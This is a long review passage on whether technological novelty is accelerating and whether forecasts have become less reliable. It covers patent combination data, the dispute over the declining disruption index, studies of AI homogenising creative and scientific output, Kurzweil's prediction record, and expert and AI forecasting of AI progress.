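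The slowdown in new codes is partly a product of how the Patent Office works. When examiners create a code, they also add it to any older patents that fit, so a building block can date from 1860 even if nobody recognised it until a century later. Under this scheme, more than nine-tenths of the modern building blocks already existed by the late nineteenth century, so a good deal of twentieth-century novelty is probably filed under old headings.

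The steady rate of new combinations is also less impressive than it looks. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had a single code, but by 2010 only about 12% did. Longer combinations are much easier to make new, since 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs. If inventors combined codes at random, they would almost never repeat a combination. About 40% of patents repeat one, which suggests that most inventors stay close to what already works.

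These results fit Martin Weitzman's account of invention better than they fit the TAP equation. In Weitzman's account, the pace of invention depends on the amount of inventive work, while in the TAP equation it depends on the number of possible combinations. In the patent record, the number of new combinations follows the number of patents, however many combinations have become possible.

Youn and colleagues also measured how closely related the combined technologies were. They called a combination "narrow" if all its codes came from just one of the Patent Office's 474 broad classes. About half of combinations were narrow before 1930, and about 30% were in the decades after the Second World War. The share began rising around 1970 and was back to about half by 2010. So inventors increasingly combined closely related technologies while computing was growing fastest.

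Narrow combinations can still be important. The patent on recombinant DNA, which helped start the biotechnology industry, has 24 codes, 20 of them from a single class.

### Is new work less disruptive?

A much more famous study asked whether new work replaces old work. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, examined 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents using the *CD index*. The index depends on what later papers cite:

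CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

- *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score of 1 means the paper has completely displaced its sources, and −1 means every paper that cites it also cites them. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which applied existing theorems to the structure of electrons, scores −0.22, though both papers contributed to Nobel prizes.

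The average score in the social sciences fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010, and in the physical sciences from 0.36 to zero. For computer and communications patents, it fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010.

The language of titles also became less varied. The ratio of different words to total words fell by 76% to 88% for papers, depending on the field. Heaps' law predicts some of that fall, because the ratio declines as any body of text grows. If the law's exponent β is 0.5, ten times as many words reduce the ratio by about two thirds, even if nobody has become less original.

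### Missing references

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) traced most of the fall in the scores to a flaw in the data. If a database records no references for a paper, it can't show later papers citing those references. *B* and *R* are therefore zero, and the paper scores exactly 1 once it is cited. Nearly a million papers in the original study scored 1, but a bug in the plotting software hid them from the graphs of the score distribution.

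Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers recorded without references in a similar open database and found that 93 did have references. For patents, the figure was 98 out of 100. Such errors are more common in older records, so old work looks more disruptive than it was. When they removed the entries that scored 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and became much smaller for patents.

The average score mostly measures how common papers that score 1 are. In their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) say that 4.3% of their papers score 1 and that the average score is 0.040. Those 4.3% alone contribute 0.043 to the average, so the rest must average roughly zero.

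In their reply, Park and colleagues defend their finding of a decline by arguing that the critics' data were poor. A fifth of the critics' sample was not research, and it included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which cite nothing. Park and colleagues also found that scores still fell when they used the critics' data and excluded everything without references. The average paper dropped by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

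Most papers have nearly the same score, so a small change in score can cause a large change in percentile rank. According to Park and colleagues' figures, adding 0.082 to the score of a paper in the middle of the ranking moves it to the 93rd percentile.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day, 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park now works. The two sides still disagree about the basic result. The critics' university, VUB in Brussels, maintains that correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline, although the title of the published critique now says only that they "can partially drive" it. *The Economist* reports that the critics reconstructed how the original study used a closed database, and that one of the study's authors thinks they did so improperly. Because the database is closed, outsiders can't easily check who is right.

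### Longer reference lists

The index has another problem that better records wouldn't fix. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that papers now cite far more sources. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. The more references a paper has, the more later papers will cite at least one of them, which increases *R*. In the example above, raising *R* from 2 to 32 lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.1, even though citations to the new paper haven't changed.

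After controlling for this and other changes, Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness rose very slightly between 2005 and 2015. But their data start in 1995, after most of the decline that Park and colleagues reported, so they can't show what happened before then.

Studies that don't use citations avoid both problems. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Instead of citations, some use the text of patents, the features of cars and mobile phones, recordings of Brazilian forró music, or images of Japanese woodblock prints. One found that by 2010 the average disruptive potential of US patents, judged from their text, had fallen to about a quarter of its peak.

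That makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to citations. But the inventory isn't an independent check, because all three researchers who wrote the 2023 study also helped write the inventory. The inventory team also found most of the studies by looking for work that cited one of four papers, two of which they had written themselves. Some decline in disruptiveness seems likely, but it was probably less steep than the original graphs show.

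The evidence on AI is mixed. One study in the inventory found that AI research papers became more disruptive after 2014, while another found that AI patents became less disruptive over two decades.

Even if the decline in disruption were certain, it would be little evidence for or against a novelty explosion, because disruption is not the same as variety. The number of species stays the same when a new species drives out an old one, but rises when the new species finds its own niche. Similarly, if new technologies accumulate alongside old ones, disruption could be low while variety grows rapidly. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject even the more modest use of the index as a measure of innovation.

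### Better stories, more alike

Most of this evidence predates the large language models that people now use to write and develop ideas. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an early experiment in which some short-story writers could get ideas from a language model and others worked alone. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to each other than the stories people wrote without help.

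Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off. A writer has good reason to use the model and little reason to worry about how many others end up with a similar plot. The effect might be smaller if writers used different models, as long as those models produced different ideas.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how similar AI models' answers are. They collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, and reported results for 25 models in detail. They compared the answers by their embeddings, on a scale where 1 means identical.

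In 79% of cases, a single language model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise a phone case. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

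### What counts as similar?

Two answers to the same request are bound to share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so some of the 0.8 similarity is to be expected. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of randomly paired answers, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference. Most of those pairs answer different requests, so a low figure is also to be expected. In the current version of the paper, they say that this reference is not a matched baseline.

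Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a fairer comparison by looking at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that two models produced the same idea. But the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still a real effect to explain.

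They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models, collecting 750 answers. A river appeared in about 80% of the answers. A weaver appeared in 14%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when every metaphor was counted, but much of that variety came from five models that often offered a list to choose from. Among answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number was only 1.9, and 85% used the river.

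Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the answers do not form two groups, but in this example their correction makes the models look more uniform. Time may be an unusually bad case, since it was among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. So the models can produce less common ideas, but many users won't ask for them.

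Neither study gave the same requests to people. Many people would also compare time to a river, so without a human sample the studies can't show whether the models are less varied than the people whose work they might replace. Doshi and Hauser's experiment included that comparison, which makes it better evidence that AI help reduces variety, though it covered only one kind of task and an early generation of models.

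### Which topics do scientists study with AI?

Scientific papers provide a larger test outside the laboratory. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI and checked its classifications against human experts' judgements. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of them used older machine-learning methods, and the evidence on generative AI is still preliminary.

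To measure variety, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding and calculated the "diameter" of the space that a batch of papers covered. The diameter was typically 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields. Researchers who followed up AI papers also engaged with one another 22% less.

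The comparison doesn't establish the claim in the paper's summary that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that science studies. Adding AI papers on a narrow range of topics doesn't reduce the range that science covers unless scientists abandon other topics to write them. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so they could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by much. The result is better read as a warning about what might happen if most research came to resemble today's AI research.

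The narrowness is probably due to differences in how much data is available. Hao and colleagues found that scientists' use of AI on a topic was related to the amount of available data, but had almost no relation to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could learn from a large collection of structures that biologists had already determined. A field without such a collection offers AI much less to learn from. If this explanation is right, the narrowing could ease as researchers collect data on neglected subjects, or as AI gets better at learning from a few examples.

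*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) finds that research using AI scores higher on novelty, including for new combinations, and on citations. This appears to contradict the previous result, but both can be true. Suppose ten biologists doing routine work on ten different organisms all switch to designing proteins with AI. Each paper may be more original than before, while the ten biologists together cover a narrower range of topics. Doshi and Hauser found the same pattern in stories. The newer study also finds that the effect depends heavily on how scientists adopt AI, with high novelty where they adapt it to their own field rather than simply importing it as a tool.

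AI systems have also made discoveries of their own, such as new methods for multiplying matrices, and they now write mathematical proofs. But we can't tell from these successes whether AI spreads research over more topics or concentrates it on fewer.

### Do the leaders pull away?

Anders Sandberg asked in 1998 whether groups that get a technology early would leave the others behind. Scientists who use AI are ahead of those who don't. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use it publish about three times as many papers a year and receive nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who use it lead their first project 1.37 years sooner. More successful scientists may be more likely to take up AI, but the advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

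A single ratio covering several decades can't show whether this lead is growing. Meanwhile, more scientists are joining the leading group, those who use AI. Between 1980 and 2025, the share of researchers using AI grew 135-fold in geology and 362-fold in physics. Those multiples are large partly because hardly anyone used AI in 1980, but growth was also faster in each successive era of the technology.

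Sandberg doubted that a small group could get far ahead on its own, because it would need ever more specialists. But Hao and colleagues found that teams that use AI are on average 1.33 people (19%) smaller, with 31% fewer junior scientists but only 11% fewer senior ones. This is far from showing that a handful of people could outgrow the world economy, but it is the opposite of the change Sandberg expected.

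Other evidence points to followers catching up. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, AI ideas helped the weaker writers most, which narrowed the gap between writers. Companies that build AI also seem to make similar products. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may give similar answers because they share training data sources, or because some have learned from text that other models wrote. In both cases, the process that helps followers catch up also makes them more like the leader, so it may be hard to narrow the gap while keeping a large variety.

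### Has more output meant more kinds?

The answer depends on what one counts.

| What researchers measured | Period or setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of technologies | US patents, 1790–2010 | Rising in step with patents |
| Building blocks | US patents, 1790–2010 | Rising very slowly since about 1870 |
| Combinations across broad classes | US patents since 1970 | Falling as a share |
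| Disruptive work | Papers and patents since 1945 | Probably falling as a share, by a disputed amount |
| Differences between stories | With and without AI ideas | Smaller with AI |
| Range of topics | Papers with and without AI | Slightly narrower with AI |

The number of patents that combine broad classes of technology can rise even as their share of all patents falls. If a country goes from 1,000 patents a year to 10,000 and the share that combine broad classes drops from 70% to 50%, the number of such patents still rises from 700 to 5,000. By that count, inventors have produced far more variety than ever, because they have produced far more patents. But someone who samples a few patents at random will tend to find them more alike than before.

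Park and colleagues found that the number of papers and patents with very high disruption scores stayed almost constant for decades while total output grew enormously. If that is right, most of the extra effort went into building on existing work. But the missing references affect this result too. Many of the highest scores among older papers come from database errors, so the true number of highly disruptive papers may have been lower in the past and risen since.

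As technology's total output has grown, so has the number of combinations, but the patent codes don't show many more building blocks. This supports the claim that the number of kinds of thing keeps growing, but not an explosion in the strict sense of the TAP equation. The patent data also end in 2010, before modern AI had much influence on invention. AI's effect on variety may depend on how many people use the same few models and how often they accept the first answer.

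## Have forecasts become less reliable as change has sped up?

If a prediction horizon is getting closer, forecasts made a fixed time ahead should get worse. A one-year forecast made in 2025 should miss by more than one made in 2015, even for carefully measured quantities. If novelty is the main obstacle, forecasters should predict known quantities reasonably well and fail mostly because they didn't ask about new kinds of product, institution or conflict that turned out to matter.

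Both can happen at once, since a new kind of thing can also disrupt an old trend. Evidence that measured trends continue while the surprises come from elsewhere would favour the novelty picture, but the horizon would be favoured if the trends themselves became impossible to extend even a year ahead.

Reliability also depends on whether one measures errors in levels or in dates, because faster change makes forecasts of levels less accurate even when forecasts of dates are as good as ever. Suppose a forecaster expects an AI ability to reach some level eight months later than it does. She underestimates the ability by a factor of two if it doubles every eight months, but by a factor of four if it doubles every four months.

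### Kurzweil's marks

Few futurists have written down as many dated predictions as Kurzweil. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains hundreds, for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. His often-repeated figure of 86% combines the first two groups. He counted a prediction as "essentially correct" if he thought it was only a few years from coming true, because the book gave its dates by decade.

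To get a more independent score, Stuart Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false (*Assessing Kurzweil*, 2013). He used nine volunteers of his own and a separate group from the website Youtopia. He later repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

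| Predictions for | Who judged them | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 14%, mostly "partially correct" |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's scores and the volunteers' comes from how they read the predictions. Kurzweil marked as true his prediction that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, because people carried smartphones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. He also counted cameras and music players as portable computers, which made it true that most portable computers had no keyboard. Either reading is defensible, but a forecaster who usually chooses the favourable one will score highly. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist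 Andy Hines reports a similar result for his own team's forecasts, which he rated 66% correct and 22% essentially correct.

A percentage also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers graded these as two predictions, and the second was much safer. In a review of several futurists, Dan Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, but Caplan mainly bet against other people's bad predictions, while Kurzweil took far more risks. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific, although nobody has a good way to calculate how many would come true by chance.

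Kurzweil made both sets of predictions in the same book, one for ten years ahead and the other for twenty. Longer forecasts are usually less accurate at any pace of change, so the drop from 42% to 24% isn't evidence that the range of reliable forecasting is shrinking. A proper test would compare his original ten-year predictions with ten-year predictions he made in 2009.

The world of 2019 was also more familiar than Kurzweil expected, whereas people who believe in a horizon expect the future to be stranger than anyone can foresee. The 2019 volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, and rated all five false. All were about virtual reality or lifelike telephone calls, including a claim that callers could fool people into thinking they were physically present.

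### Trends, products and people

Kurzweil thinks nobody can know which company or technical standard will win, or when peace will come to the Middle East, but his books contain many predictions about society. Alex Knapp of *Forbes* reviewed his predictions for 2009 and found most of them wrong. The New Atlantis, discussing that review, highlights the prediction that advances in computing would have produced continued economic expansion. Much of the world was in recession in 2009, even though computing had kept getting cheaper.

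Kurzweil made mistakes about hardware as well as people, and his two best-rated predictions for 2019 were both social. One was that the human underclass would still be an issue, and the other was that privacy would still be a political problem despite nearly unbreakable encryption. Some of his hardware predictions failed badly, such as the one that carbon nanotube chips would be common. A commenter on Armstrong's post who had graded the predictions himself thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did better on software, including speech recognition and translation apps.

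A measured quantity, such as the price of computing, is safer to forecast than the success of a particular product. Many different inventions can make computing cheaper, but a forecast of nanotube chips succeeds only if that one method beats its rivals. Even so, the decline in computing prices later fell well behind Kurzweil's forecast.

Kurzweil's record is the best documented in futurism, but none of these scores directly tests the novelty picture, because they cover only the statements he made and leave out what he failed to imagine. For example, he predicted self-driving cars but expected sensors in the road to guide them along motorways, and didn't foresee that engineers would put most of the intelligence in the cars. Measuring such omissions would require listing the most important developments of 2019 without looking at the book, then checking how many appear in it. Armstrong's volunteers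 were not asked to do this.

### Panels against outcomes

Organised forecasting gives better evidence, because the organisers fix the questions in advance and many people answer them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament with 169 participants, including subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record on earlier questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

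The participants underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

But the same people overestimated progress in green technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and the experts expected 60 times as much. Forecasts can therefore be badly wrong because a technology advances slowly, even when rapid change isn't making the future hard to predict.

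Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. Many questions favored the simple rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. Still, if we had already reached a horizon beyond which forecasting fails, extending old trends should have been one of the first methods to fail.

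One-year forecasts for AI did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with the results on five tests.

| What the test covers | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
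| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts of large changes. The mathematics forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and anyone who answered after that had already seen most of the increase.

More recent surveys contain some large misses. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the best score on a set of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* gives the median expert forecast as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, but the set had only 15 problems, so it had solved five. According to a comment on the report, earlier models had together solved three of the problems,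 and GPT-5.2 added only two more.

A similar thing happened in spring 2026, when the panel forecast METR's task horizon at an 80% success rate. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models before the survey closed.

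The three sets of results show that forecasters have usually expected AI to improve too slowly. This is a bias, so a forecaster who notices it can correct for it. The results don't show that AI forecasts are getting steadily worse, because they come from different people, questions and lead times and can't be joined into a trend. People also made poor AI forecasts long before progress was rapid. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the 1956 Dartmouth conference among its case studies. The conference's organisers thought a small group of scientists could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstract thought in a single summer.

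### The harder subject may be politics

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, published a story called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that most of its technical predictions came true and most of its political and cultural ones did not. Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots that write notes to themselves, and then agents. He also expected a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological blocs, but neither happened.

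Nardo finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in 2025. Its technical predictions are roughly on track. But it also predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are still competing. Nardo expects politics, economics and culture to influence AI more over time, so forecasting will get harder even if forecasters extrapolate technical trends as well as they do now.

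This fits the novelty picture better than the horizon picture, but not perfectly. Kokotajlo predicted too much propaganda, censorship and centralised industry, which are all old categories, rather than missing a new kind of institution. Political forecasts were also unreliable long before AI, so their failures may have nothing to do with faster change.

Nardo adds that forecasts have become less precise. *What 2026 Looks Like* took a weekend to write and describes a single course of events, while the forecasts behind *AI 2027* took a team months and give broad ranges. But precision is a poor measure of reliability, because a forecaster who replaces a single date with a wide range may know just as much as before and be more honest about the uncertainty.

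### Is it the horizon or the definition?

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 still has three years to run, so it can't be judged yet. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute Turing tests. Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor requires a much tougher version, in which three judges each interview every candidate for two hours. Even a machine that passed that test might be unable to do most people's jobs.

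The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) panel uses a more demanding standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

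Between 2021 and 2023, the median date for a first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from around the middle of the century to the early 2030s. It has moved much less since. Metaculus requires the system to pass a long conversation test, do well on sets of questions and programming problems, and assemble a model car. That includes physical work, which FRI's definition leaves out, but doesn't require beating top professionals in every office job. The gap between the early 2030s and 2050 is therefore partly due to the different definitions.

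The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder". A leading AI company that had one would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project lengthened its timelines at the end of 2025, then shortened them slightly in its August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder could exist decades before a machine that meets FRI's definition, so an early date for the coder doesn't contradict a late date for that machine.

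Even the wording of a survey can cause confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) sometimes asks its panelists to predict what other panelists will conclude. A panelist might be certain how events will turn out but expect 30% of the panel to say that progress was rapid, because she thinks others will disagree about how to describe it. Her answer is therefore not necessarily the probability she gives to rapid progress. Readers of FRI's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error of this kind, and FRI revised its report.

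Experts disagree even when they answer the same question, so definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports the panel's first results, attributes about half the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about its effects. For this reason, METR (2025) ran a small survey with FRI that asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how faster AI progress would affect society under several hypothetical conditions.

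None of this shows that a horizon is near. A range from 2039 to 2065 is wide, but it is much more informative than treating every year this century as equally likely. Detecting an approaching horizon would require asking the same question, with the same definition, for many years and checking whether the ranges widened or the forecasts got worse.

Kurzweil's record gives a rough check on his 2029 date. People who thought his predictions for 2019 would come true late suggested either adding ten years or assuming that everything takes twice as long. He has given the 2029 date since 1999, so these corrections move it to 2039 or 2059, and the FRI panel's median lies about halfway between them. But his predictions about AI have been more accurate than those about virtual reality, so corrections based on his average error may be too pessimistic.

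### Do people predict what they hope to see?

Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and would be 97 in 2045. I. J. Good, born in 1916, expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge, born in 1944, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came after 2030. All three men made predictions that they could hope to live to see fulfilled.

Kevin Kelly named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people who look forward to a technology tend to predict that it will arrive at about the latest date they could still be alive to enjoy it.

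In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI with the predictors' life expectancies. They found no sign of the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive just before they die. If the law were true, a 65-year-old would tend to give a nearer date than a 35-year-old. More than a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years ahead, which explains why a few famous examples can be misleading. A 45-year-old who says "twenty years" will usually expect to live that long, even if she never thinks about her own death.

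The habit of saying "twenty years" is also suspicious because twenty years is close enough to be interesting but too far away for anyone to check soon. If people in every decade give the same answer, the predicted date keeps moving later, and their forecasts contain little information about when the technology will come. Kurzweil's forecast avoids this particular problem because his date has not moved.

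### The forecasters are changing too

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen about as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

AI systems have now reached a similar standard. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Metaculus also runs contests between teams of AI systems and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead over the ten best systems had shrunk from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26. A lead that small could easily be due to chance, though the four best individual competitors were still people.

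So far, these systems have matched people's foresight without extending it much. They have shown their skill mostly on questions that resolve within months, far sooner than 2045. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes conditional questions as a remaining weakness. An AI might forecast an election well but struggle to predict how each result would affect the stock market. When FRI tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. People need conditional forecasts to decide what to do and to forecast far ahead, since each distant event depends on many earlier ones.

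### How to forecast under either picture

Simple extrapolation did well in FRI's tournament, so a measured trend is the best starting point under both pictures. Forecasters who worry about a horizon should extend the trend only a short way and check it often, while those who worry about novelty can extend it further but shouldn't treat it as a description of the whole future.

Setting limits on an outcome is often easier than predicting it. The laws of physics rule out some outcomes, and the definition of a measure can rule out others. For example, once GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on FRI's programming question, the answer for 2026 could not be lower than 33%, because the question was about the best score so far.

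Scenarios are more useful where the outcome depends on a decision that nobody can predict. Armstrong and Sotala cite Robin Hanson's 1994 conditional prediction that if people build human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, ordinary workers will lose their jobs on a large scale. This can be a good forecast even if nobody knows when such an AI will exist. Newer forecasts from Kokotajlo's group similarly give separate ranges depending on whether AI companies agree to coordinate their pace. Under the novelty picture, a set of scenarios should also leave some probability for an outcome that isn't on the list. A forecaster can estimate how much by checking how often earlier lists left out what happened.

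Every forecast also relies on conditions that may stop holding, and its author can state them in advance. On the horizon picture, the forecast can be given an expiry date, such as the arrival of machines that do most AI research. On the novelty picture, something new could upset the forecast at any time, so the author can list particular events to watch for. Nardo notes that the AI Futures Project's model takes the political response to AI as an outside input instead of predicting it. If a government stopped companies from training larger models, the project's dates would immediately cease to hold, even if every technical trend behind them had been correct.
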